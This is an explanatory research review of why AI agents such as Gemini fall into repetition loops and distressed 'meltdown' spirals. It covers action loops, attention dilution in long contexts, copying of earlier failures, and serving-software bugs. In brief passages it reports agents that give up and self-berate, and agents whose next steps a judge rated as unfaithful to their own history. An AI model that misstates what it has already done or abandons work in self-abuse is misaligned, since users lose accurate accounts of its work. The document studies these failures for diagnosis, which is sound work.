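Cycling through clusters can be productive work or the start of a loop. Duan and colleagues took their clustering method from *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), which used it to explain why reasoning models do well. In that paper, the clusters corresponded to simple operations such as adding, multiplying or stopping to say "wait". A distilled reasoning model returned to an earlier cluster about five times per problem, far more than the model it was based on, and Minegishi and colleagues associate these cycles with better performance.

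The clusters also group different thoughts together. One of Duan's clusters contains "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful". Another includes both a new attempt at a puzzle and the remark "I'm stuck". These sentences play a similar role in the reasoning, but they are not paraphrases. The plots therefore show the model returning to the same kinds of step, but not necessarily to the same idea.

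Semantic and verbatim loops also appear to have partly different causes. Lazaridis and colleagues edited the two larger Gemma 4 models to stop verbatim loops and gave them up to 8,000 tokens. In many of the remaining failures, the models kept correcting themselves about a fact they couldn't recall, with varied remarks such as "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over". The researchers suggest that the models lacked the fact, which suppressing repetition couldn't supply. Something other than verbatim copying must have kept these outputs going, although the edits may have left part of the copying machinery intact.

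Semantic loops could thus extend the degeneration account to the July comments. But an agent that fails the same test twenty times will probably write twenty similar remarks because it is describing similar events. If every persistent subject counts as a loop, no session could be evidence against the account, because repeated wording would be a verbatim loop and varied wording would be a semantic one.

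The account needs a narrower claim, that earlier remarks make later ones of the same kind more likely than the failures alone would. If so, deleting Gemini's earlier self-criticism from the history but leaving every failed test in place should make the next comment calmer. The deletion should make little difference if each comment is a fresh reaction to failure. Replacing the earlier remarks with paraphrases would show whether the effect depends on their wording or their meaning. None of the studies above made these comparisons for distress language, so it remains unknown whether the July comments formed a loop before the last line.

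*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a small study of agents, already uses narrower categories. It distinguishes looping from drifting off the task and from being stuck, which it associates with shorter responses or growing expressions of uncertainty. Much of a meltdown might fit "stuck" better than "looping". Whether the June resignation letter counts as a loop depends on the definition. A similarity measure could well flag it as a semantic loop because nearly every sentence concerns Gemini's incompetence, but the letter keeps moving on to new points and then ends.

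## Agents that repeat actions without any sign of distress

A failing agent often gets stuck without writing anything like Gemini's June resignation letter. It repeats the same search or keeps clicking an unresponsive button, and any text it writes along the way stays unemotional. Like meltdown spirals, these action loops combine failure with repetition, so they help test whether that combination is enough to produce distress language.

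### When a repeated step is a loop

Agents often have good reasons to repeat a step. Polling a server until a job finishes, retrying after a network error and rerunning a test after an edit all involve using the same command more than once. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, therefore compare results as well as commands. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that comes back, and $\kappa$ a function that removes differences in spacing and argument order. Step $t$ is a looping action if

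$$(\kappa(a_t),\, o_t) = (\kappa(a_i),\, o_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

An action is looping when the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same observation. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time because it had not marked that server as visited, so the second and third searches were looping actions.

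If an agent checks on a job twice and reads "still running" both times, the rule counts the second check as a loop, although waiting may be right. A new observation doesn't guarantee progress either. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, the odds of failure were 1.6 times as high in tasks with an exact loop as in tasks without one, but they were twice as high in tasks where a repeated call had returned something new.

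Other researchers use different criteria for repetition. The router in *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state and intervenes at the third attempt. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, warns that a rule based on three near-identical actions in a row also flags harmless scrolling.

### How often agents loop

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. They counted a run as looping if it contained at least one looping action. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs when it had its full history. When the harness summarised older steps once the history passed 4,096 tokens, the rate rose to 57.3 percent.

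Much stronger models loop too. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21 percent of runs with its full history. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger summarising, it looped 33 percent of the time without summaries and 62 percent with them.

Looping runs failed more often in all six models that Chen and colleagues compared. The table shows four of those models, all working with summarised histories.

| Model | Failure rate, looping runs | Failure rate, loop-free runs |
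|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 12% |

A hard task could cause both looping and failure, so these gaps don't show that loops cause failure. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs still succeeded, so an agent can loop briefly by this definition and then complete the task.

### Why an agent repeats a finished step

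Chen and colleagues tested how an agent uses its own history by giving Qwen3-8B 300 summarised histories and having it choose the next action. The model repeated the latest call 3.3 percent of the time when the history included that call and its result, and 48.8 percent of the time when they were removed. Self-reinforcement alone would predict more repetition when the call is included, because its words are then in the model's context.

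A second test used 150 points at which the agent had actually looped. Before the agent first ran the repeated call, the model chose it 74 percent of the time. The rate did not change when a note was added that the model had proposed the call but not run it. With the record of the execution in the history, the rate was 16.5 percent, and deleting the record raised it to 53 percent. At 80 other points, repeating the call was reasonable because its result had changed before. There the model repeated it 52 percent of the time even with the record present, so it could partly tell a finished step from one worth checking again.

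Forgetting is therefore only one cause of action loops. In 25 percent of the summarised runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Explicitly listing past actions in the summaries helped little, and loop rates stayed between 52 and 63 percent.

Smaller models can become more likely to repeat a faulty call once it is in their history. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan added a faulty call and its error message to the history, then measured the probability that the model would make the same call next. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of the call's wording from the effect of the reported failure. The wording accounted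 for 83 percent of the increase. This looks like the copying seen in the pasting experiments, but in an agent's history.

The two studies seem to conflict, but they tested different kinds of calls. Chen and colleagues studied calls the model had chosen itself, while Gumaan inserted mistakes the models had been unlikely to make. A record of an earlier call may make a model less likely to repeat the step it would usually choose, but more likely to repeat an otherwise unlikely one. Model size may also matter.

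They do agree that agents repeat themselves more when the record of a failed attempt is deleted. In Gumaan's tests, deleting the attempt before a retry multiplied the rate of exact repeats by 2.6, because a model without randomness makes the same choice given the same context. An agent can therefore keep repeating a step without copying anything, like the small models in the graph experiments.

### Blocking loops and training them away

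Chen and colleagues also tried a simple blocker that refused to run an exact repeat and returned the earlier result with a warning. Few repeated calls ran, but the model kept proposing them in 71.3 percent of tasks, compared with 69.8 percent without the blocker. The number of steps and the success rate barely changed. Changing how the model picked its tokens didn't reduce looping either. The loop rate was 63 percent at a temperature of 0.7 and 66 percent with a repetition penalty, compared with 57 percent under plain greedy decoding.

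Their own remedy, DeLoop, trains the model on its recoveries. Whenever an agent loops and later does something else, the looping action $y^-$ becomes a bad example and the first different, non-looping action $y^+$ a good one. Both go with the history $x$ from just before the looping action. The training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

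where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the recovery over the loop more than the original did. Nobody has to label the examples, and most of them came from runs that failed.

After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1 percent of runs instead of 57.3 percent and took about 5 steps per task instead of 15. However, much of what it learned was to stop rather than to recover. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the trained model chose the recorded recovery about as often as before, but it submitted an answer in 24 percent of cases, up from 4 percent.

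The results allow a check on whether loops cause failure. Qwen3-8B's looping runs failed 17 percentage points more often than its other runs, and training cut the loop rate by 51 points. If loops had caused the whole difference, the success rate should have risen by about $0.51 \times 17$, or 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a rise of 7 points, and the actual rise was 7.2. Loops may therefore have mostly accompanied failure in the smaller model but helped cause it in the larger one. The check is crude because training also made both models finish sooner, which could have lowered their success rates.

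### Puzzles, screens and a locked box

A measure that counts only persistent repetition gives a different picture of the strongest models. *TIDE* (2026) defines a cycle as a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and a loop as the same cycle performed again immediately. Its loop ratio is

$$LR = \frac{\text{actions spent in repeated cycles}}{\text{all actions}}$$

If an agent pushes a locked door five times in a run of ten actions, the first push is a cycle and the other four are loops, so the loop ratio is 40 percent. Across five environments, including a block-stacking puzzle and a simulated shop, Mistral-7B's loop ratio ranged from 10 to 63 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never exceeded 0.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low ratio is compatible with the 21 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because DeLoop counts a whole run as looping if it contains one repeated call,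 which adds very little to a loop ratio.

Agents that operate screens get stuck in more obvious ways. In *iOSWorld*, half of a Qwen3.5 agent's failures were loops, including one with 38 consecutive identical swipes. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that a small web agent clicked the same spot at least four times without effect in 29 of 100 runs. *CANDID* (2026) tested agents small enough to run locally and used a detector to warn them when they were looping, but they frequently repeated the same behaviour anyway. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which covers 3,718 runs by eleven models, 65 percent of failed runs contained loops, a higher share than among successful runs.

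A robotics experiment suggests that some loops continue because nothing in the agent's view changes. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave models a mechanical puzzle box with four moving parts, some of which block others. OpenAI's o1, controlling a real robot arm, opened the box in 80 percent of trials whether it saw camera images or an exact description of each part's position. It reached that rate in 11 steps with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the images much more often.

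Zenkri and Brock then ran a simulated version with GPT-4o and deliberately gave it false reports of some results. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23 percent of trials, and about 80 percent of trials contained a repeated sequence of at least three actions. When 40 percent of the reports were false, the success rate was almost three times as high and loops were about a quarter less common. When the share of false reports was higher still, the success rate fell and loops became more common again.

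When a part is stuck, an accurate report shows the same state as before, so little in the context prompts the model to choose differently. A false report changes the context and may lead the model to try something else. However, solving the puzzle ends the trial and leaves less time for repetition, so some of the link between loops and failure results from how loops are measured. The experiment also used older models, and it doesn't show that noise would help a coding agent.

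### Why calm loops matter

Being stuck does not seem to be enough to cause a meltdown, since meltdowns would then be about as common as stuck agents. Action loops appear in a large share of failed runs on several benchmarks, whereas the Gemini reports of 2025 consist of a handful of screenshots. The models that loop most also aren't necessarily the ones known for meltdowns. Mistral-7B looped constantly in *TIDE*'s puzzles but has no reputation for meltdowns, while Gemini 2.5 models almost never looped, even though the Gemini family is known for them. Screenshots are a poor way to count meltdowns, however, because most failed sessions never reach social media and far more people may be watching Gemini than Mistral-7B.

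Calm loops are consistent with the degeneration account. If a loop's wording is incidental, most loops should be calm, and only a few should happen to contain distress language. But the account must then explain where that language comes from. Failure and repetition also occur in calm loops, so something else must cause the distress language, such as a response to failure that some models learned in training. That would contradict the onset claim.

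These agents may seem calm only because of what the logs record. Many harnesses log only tool calls, and some models have learned to write very little between them. Chen and colleagues' detector uses only actions and observations, so their loop rates don't measure tone. Zenkri and Brock asked for a short rationale in a fixed format, and o1's reasoning is hidden, which leaves little room for distress to show.

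Some looping agents did write at length, and the published examples are calm. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report on cybersecurity tests of two unnamed models whose reasoning was logged. One model made the same call at least three times in a row in 12 percent of its runs, and the other did so in 29 percent. In 55 percent of one model's runs, more than 75 percent of the words in two consecutive pieces of reasoning appeared in both at some point. One agent got stuck while trying to quit and wrote on two consecutive turns, "I am giving up. The system is consistently unresponsive to tool calls." The agent sounded hopeless about its task, but it blamed the system and did not insult itself.

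In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze agents' histories at difficult points and recorded each agent's next thought and action. One agent, after trying to message a colleague with no effect, repeated its earlier thought and action word for word without mentioning the first attempt. Another wrote that it had tried several times to send a file and asked the user to send it manually. When the history already contained repeated actions, a judge model rated the next step as clearly unfaithful to that history in 21 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the model tested. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 33 percent.

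The researchers chose these examples to illustrate other problems, and neither team counted distress language. The examples show that an agent can be stuck and talkative yet calm, but not how often this happens. A first estimate would not take much work, since someone could read all 64 looping runs that make up Gemini 3.1 Pro's 21 percent. If distress language appeared in 5 percent of such runs, they would expect to find about three cases. The harness would have to save the model's commentary, as Cursor did in the July session.

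Even if terse training does hide distress language in many models, the onset claim would still fail, because training would then help determine whether a stuck agent writes about its failure in distress or just repeats the same call.

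## Long contexts and diluted attention

The July session was long as well as unsuccessful, and each attempt to fix the compiler added text to the context. The length of the context might explain some of the spiral, regardless of its content.

A long run changes three things. Each token in the context gets a smaller share of the model's attention, which is called attention dilution. The history fills up with the model's own failures, which the model can copy. The context may also become longer than most of the model's training texts. The first and third changes come from length itself, but a short history can also be full of failures.

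### How attention thins out

Attention is a softmax over the scores of earlier tokens. Suppose that one token in a context of $n$ is relevant, and that its score exceeds all the others by $d$. Its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^d}{e^d + n - 1}$$

With $d = 5$, the relevant token gets 148 times as much attention as any other. Its share of the total is 13 percent in a context of 1,000 tokens, 1.5 percent at 10,000 and 0.15 percent at 100,000. The head still gives the token the same advantage over each of the others, but the small weights of the other tokens add up.

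To keep a token's share of the attention constant, its lead $d$ has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. A token needs a lead of 6.9 to get half of the attention at 1,000 tokens, and 11.5 at 100,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax has this property and that an alternative called entmax does not. Entmax can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them doesn't reduce the weight on the relevant ones.

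In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that attention must eventually dilute in any softmax head that covers the whole context, as the context grows. A model's fixed vocabulary limits how far apart a head's scores can be. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$, no token in a context of $n$ tokens can get more than $e^\delta/n$ of the attention, a limit that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

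How soon dilution matters depends on $\delta$, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. The researchers gave two of Google's open Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured this gap in every head. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. At 100,000 tokens, a head with an average gap could give a single token at most about 0.3 percent of its attention. But the widest gap in the smaller model was 14.8, which would allow up to 96 percent. The widest in the larger model was 32.7, which makes dilution negligible for that head at any length in use today.

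Sharper heads therefore partly protect real models from dilution. Some models also use local attention, which limits a head to a fixed number of recent tokens, or sparse attention, which limits it to a selection of tokens, so $n$ stops growing. Many heads also put their spare attention on the first few tokens of the context, known as attention sinks. When no token matches such a head's query, the head adds very little to the output, rather than a blend of thousands of irrelevant tokens.

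Dilution also affects text that appears once more than text that recurs. If a remark recurs every 1,000 tokens, the number of matches grows in proportion to the context. With a lead of 5, the matches together get about 13 percent of the attention at both 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, while an instruction that the user gave only once drops to 0.15 percent at 100,000. In a long failing session, the model's recurring complaints could therefore come to get more attention than the user's instructions.

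That calculation describes a single idealised head, but measurements on real agents are consistent with it. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that as the history grew, the share of attention on the agent's own earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the standing instructions fell and the share on new input stayed about level. Attention also tended to line up by position, so that a model writing the tenth token of a reply attended disproportionately to tokens near the tenth place in its earlier replies.

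### Length on its own

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and put filler between the information and the question. The filler was essays in one version and blank space in another. In a third version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it.

Masking rules out dilution, because the model attends to the same tokens as in the short problem, only further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy still fell from 86 to 67 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 57 to 7 percent on programming. Du and colleagues attribute this to a bias in training towards certain positions, so the drop is probably an effect of unfamiliar length. Commercial models did better with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and Gemini 2.0 gained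 6.

Agents can be just as sensitive. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) put up to 200,000 random tokens after the instructions for simple tool-use tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast officially accepts 2 million tokens, but its score fell to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points. *Context Rot*, a study by Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) at the AI database company Chroma, reports that performance fell as inputs got longer, even on very simple tasks such as copying out a series of repeated words.

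Models from around the start of 2026 still lost accuracy as contexts grew, though at very different rates. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests agents in environments whose descriptions grow from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the shortest descriptions, with 96 percent accuracy, while GPT-5.2 held up better on the longest. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped rising for most models, even though there was more to explore.

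These results show that length alone can make a model fail at tasks more often. Because the researchers measured task success, we can't tell from the results whether length also makes a model repeat itself or use distress language.

### Copying a record of failure

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of length from that of accumulated errors by editing the history. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn but became less accurate over later turns. The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, without changing the number of turns.

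When the history was entirely correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so length hardly affected them. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes they made. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to simply continue the text. Another possible reason is that the history left out their earlier reasoning.

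The researchers also reviewed descriptions of failed agent runs on three more realistic benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this effect.

A single error in a model's context can carry through its later output. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records and number each one. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history, it went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

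Serval's experiment also shows that the kind of text can matter more than the amount. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the numbering fail in every run, although it lengthened the prompt by only about 14 percent at step 100.

Neither study looked at tone, but a record of despair could perpetuate itself in the same way.

### Gemini plays Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It sometimes repeated itself and sometimes wrote as if in a panic, but the report links the two problems to different circumstances.

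Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal and gives no counts.

The report describes the model as simulating "panic" when, for example, the agent's Pokémon were low on health or on power points, which limit how often they can use their moves. In its thoughts, the model kept repeating that it had to heal them immediately or escape from the dungeon. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and it stopped using its pathfinding tool for stretches of the game. This happened often enough that viewers on the streaming site Twitch noticed.

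The report doesn't connect the panic to a long context. The model was repeating an alarmed thought in response to events in the game, which counts against the onset claim. This case is weak evidence about meltdowns, though, because the report doesn't mention self-abuse, and healing is a sensible goal when health is low.

The length of the history is also hard to interpret here, because the harness summarised it every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. False information sometimes got into the summaries and the list of goals, where it could persist even though the history was shortened, and removing it could take a very long time. The report calls this context poisoning and links it to the agent's loops.

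### When a shorter history makes things worse

Summarising the history roughly doubled the loop rate of Chen and colleagues' agent, and cutting off old steps led to loops in 65 percent of runs. If length caused repetition, shortening the history should have reduced it. Shortening can cause repetition because, as *LOCA-bench* explains, agents have to repeat tool calls to recover old content that no longer fits in the context.

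In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine mostly older models the same tasks with full and shortened histories. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36 percent with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that agents get worse because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. But these tasks had at most 32 short steps, so they are weak evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) also reports that agents succeeded less often and took more steps when the harness compressed their history into a smaller window.

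Wan and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-8B, the model Chen and colleagues used most. Its average score across eight environments, including mazes and a simulated shop, was 54 with the full history. The score rose to 69 when the harness let the history grow to 12 rounds and then deleted all but the latest round.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting history can cause failures when a task depends on early information, and Chen's agents needed the record of what they had already done. Wan's agents also sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and loops are easier to escape at that setting than under the greedy decoding in Chen's main tests.

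The size of the history also matters. Chen's harness started summarising at about 4,000 tokens, when there is little dilution to remove. In tests on LOCA-bench with up to 256,000 tokens, *Beyond Memory* (2026) found that compressing the history made success decline more gradually at the longer lengths. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B recite the relevant information and then answer from the recitation alone, which raised its mathematics score at about 26,000 tokens from 36 to 67 percent. Shortening the history therefore helps when it removes distracting text but keeps the record of finished work, since losing that record causes repetition.

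### Length or failure

Distress language can build up in a conversation much shorter than a typical coding-agent session. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers gave models an impossible number puzzle and rejected every answer. Within eight turns, the average frustration score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5, on a scale where 5 counts as high negative emotion.

A frustrated tone can also disappear when the context is at its longest. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that judge-rated frustration grew with each rejection, then fell to almost zero when the next message was neutral, although the model's own reports of negative feelings stayed elevated. If context length had been causing the frustrated tone, one more message should not have ended it. The earlier frustrated replies were also still in the context, so they were not enough to sustain the tone.

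Agents on long tasks provide similar evidence. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that among coding runs with similar prompt lengths, success still tended to fall as tasks required more interdependent repairs. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, agents' breakdowns had no clear connection with when their context windows filled up.

Long contexts therefore seem mostly to accompany long runs of failure, not to trigger spirals. They may still contribute indirectly, because a model that is less accurate at 100,000 tokens will fail more often, and each failure is another occasion for it to write self-blaming text that it can then copy.

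Researchers could separate the effects of context length and repeated failure by testing an open model that produces spirals, such as Gemma. They would write histories that vary length and failure independently, then have the harness report another failed test and score the model's next comment for distress. Because the failure is scripted, a long context could not cause distress just by making the model worse at the task.

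| Length of history | Failed tests in it | Next comment if length is the trigger | Next comment if failure is the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 2 | Calm | Calm |
| 100,000 tokens | 2 | Distressed | Calm |
| 5,000 tokens | 20 | Calm | Distressed |
| 100,000 tokens | 20 | Distressed | Distressed |

The extra text in the long histories should be neutral, such as documentation and file listings, because a record of successful work might reduce distress for reasons unrelated to length. If the long histories did cause distress, masking the extra text would show whether diluted attention was responsible.

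The histories with 20 failures should also come in two versions, with and without the model's own comments on them, as in the deletion test for semantic loops. If the model is copying its comments, neutral filler should also make its next comment calmer, because it dilutes attention to the earlier ones. With a lead of 5 and one matching token per comment, 20 comments would get 37 percent of a head's attention at 5,000 tokens but only 3 percent at 100,000, so a longer context would make the spiral milder.

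## Faults in the software that serves the model

The explanations so far all concern what a model computes from its context. But Google called its problem a "bug", and a fault in the software that serves a model can spoil the output even when the model works properly. If such a fault caused the meltdowns, they only looked like ordinary repetition loops.

### From trained weights to displayed text

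A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The serving stack is the software that uses those weights to turn a user's request into displayed text. Faults in different parts of the stack should produce different symptoms.

| Part | What it does | Likely sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends | The model confuses the speakers or answers less well |
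| Routing | Sends each request to one of many servers | Some users get worse answers than others |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights less precisely to save memory | Less accurate answers, or nonsense in bad cases |
| Kernels | Do the arithmetic on the chips | Anything from small mistakes to gibberish |
| KV cache | Keeps the values attention computed for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them | Garbled text, forgotten instructions or text from another request |
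| Sampling code | Applies temperature and top-p, then draws a token | Out-of-place tokens, or loops if it draws too greedily |
| Stop tokens | Tell the software to end the output | Text that continues after the answer is complete |

Faults in the sampling code or the stop tokens could cause fluent loops. A server that mistakenly set the temperature to zero would decode greedily, so its text would look normal but loop far more often. If the software wrongly blocked the stop token, the model would have to keep writing after it had finished, with no good way to continue. That could explain why the July session ended in a repeated sentence after an otherwise complete report, but not the despondent comments on the twenty or so attempts before the report.

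### OpenAI's kernels and Anthropic's three bugs

On 20 February 2024, OpenAI's models began producing sequences of words that made no sense. OpenAI (2024) traced this to a bug, introduced by an optimisation, that made kernels give incorrect results on some graphics chip configurations. The models therefore chose slightly wrong numbers when picking tokens.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had a longer episode in August and September 2025. Its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The first, a routing error, began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a context window of 1 million tokens. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*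 (2025). Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

The second bug was a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had syntax errors.

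The third fault came from a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to select the most probable candidates. The compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until engineers removed the workaround in late August. After that, the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

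Corrupted tokens would tend to break a verbatim loop rather than sustain it. If the sampler dropped the most likely token, the output would leave the loop at once. A fault that replaced 1 percent of tokens at random would have had only about a 1 percent chance of leaving all 430 tokens of the July loop intact.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware, users' reports seemed inconsistent.

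### Faults that do cause repetition

Software faults can cause repetition, but they more often cause other kinds of wrong output. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five open-source programs for running models. Of the 102 that produced the wrong text, 37 mainly produced garbled characters and 20 meaningless text. Another 17 made outputs change with the software or settings when they shouldn't have, and 15 produced outputs of the wrong length, including some that never stopped. Only 13 caused excessive repetition. In one of those, the model kept writing the letter "e", whereas a meltdown spiral can repeat a whole sentence, such as one about being a disgrace.

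A case from 2026 is closer because it involved coding agents. Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, rare characters and repetition during complex tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news article, summarizes the company's account, *Scaling Pain*. Zhipu's engineers couldn't reproduce the problems under normal conditions, but when they simulated heavy traffic, 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 went wrong. They found two faults in how the software handled the KV cache. It could reuse memory while another machine was still writing to it, and it could read cached values before they had finished loading.

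Zhipu distinguished the symptoms using speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. Garbled outputs had unusually few accepted tokens, while repetitive ones had unusually many. Repeated text is very easy to predict whatever caused the repetition, so a high acceptance rate indicates a loop but not its cause. The July loop would presumably have had a high acceptance rate whether or not Google's cache was working.

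Faults can also leave the text fluent. Some layers of Google's open model Gemma 3 attend only to a window of recent tokens, and vLLM, a popular program for running models, wrongly applied that window to every layer. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fault lowered the model's accuracy on a common-sense test by nearly 30 percent, and that developers spent months misdiagnosing it. When asked to add up a food order, the faulty version gave a grammatical, on-topic answer that counted the price of the sandwiches three times and left out the chips and cookies.

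In a long coding session, a fault like this could hide the user's instructions from the model and leave it attending mainly to its own recent complaints. Nobody has reported a meltdown with this cause, but this sort of fault might produce one, since it narrows what the model attends to without scrambling the words.

The harness can also cause fluent repetition. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the result as forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The underlying model service was unaffected. This fits Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which deleting the record of a finished step made an agent much more likely to repeat it.

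Cache faults can produce fluent text about the wrong subject. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that between 27 August and 9 September 2026, the internet company Cloudflare returned 155 responses from GLM-5.3 that contained text from other customers' requests. All 155 prompts were longer than 681,280 tokens, the most the cache could hold. Cloudflare had known about the limit but expected the software to reject longer prompts.

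Gemini's spirals were fluent and stayed on the subject of the failed task, so the wrong-token faults of 2024 and 2025 are an unlikely cause. The spirals could still have come from a sampler that had become too greedy, a cache that lost part of the context or a harness that deleted some of the history.

### What "infinite looping bug" could have meant

Kilpatrick's phrase could refer to a fault in Google's serving stack, a missing check that should have stopped repetitive output, or a tendency of the model itself. Software companies use the word "bug" for all three. The updates that Google shipped within a month don't narrow it down, because a company can address any of them in that time.

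Nothing cut off the July output even after the fiftieth copy, so a check for repetition was either missing or ineffective. This fault explains how long the loop ran, but not why it started.

Reports on Google's developer forum give some reason to suspect the model. In *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops*, a Google employee described a homemade coding tool in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated sentences, sometimes endlessly, after reading a folder of documents. The same instructions and tools worked well with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the coding tool alone was probably not at fault. However, the comparison can't show whether the fault was in Gemini or in Google's servers. A particular kind of input triggered the repetition, which suggests a tendency of the model more than a random hardware error. But a folder of documents also makes a long prompt, and long prompts can trigger cache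 faults, as in the Cloudflare case.

According to *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, another user, who suspected neither the tool nor the prompt, found that 3 to 5 percent of requests fell into endless reasoning when more than 100 were sent at once. This resembles Zhipu's problem with heavy traffic, but the report includes no failure rate for requests sent one at a time. Even if 4 percent of requests looped regardless of traffic, someone who sent only 20 would have a 44 percent chance of seeing no loops and could wrongly conclude that heavy traffic caused them.

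A reply in a third thread, *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, blamed the agent's behaviour, suggesting that the agent had met an unexpected error and tried too hard to fix it without help. This would be an action loop, so people on Google's forum use "infinite loop bug" for more than one problem.

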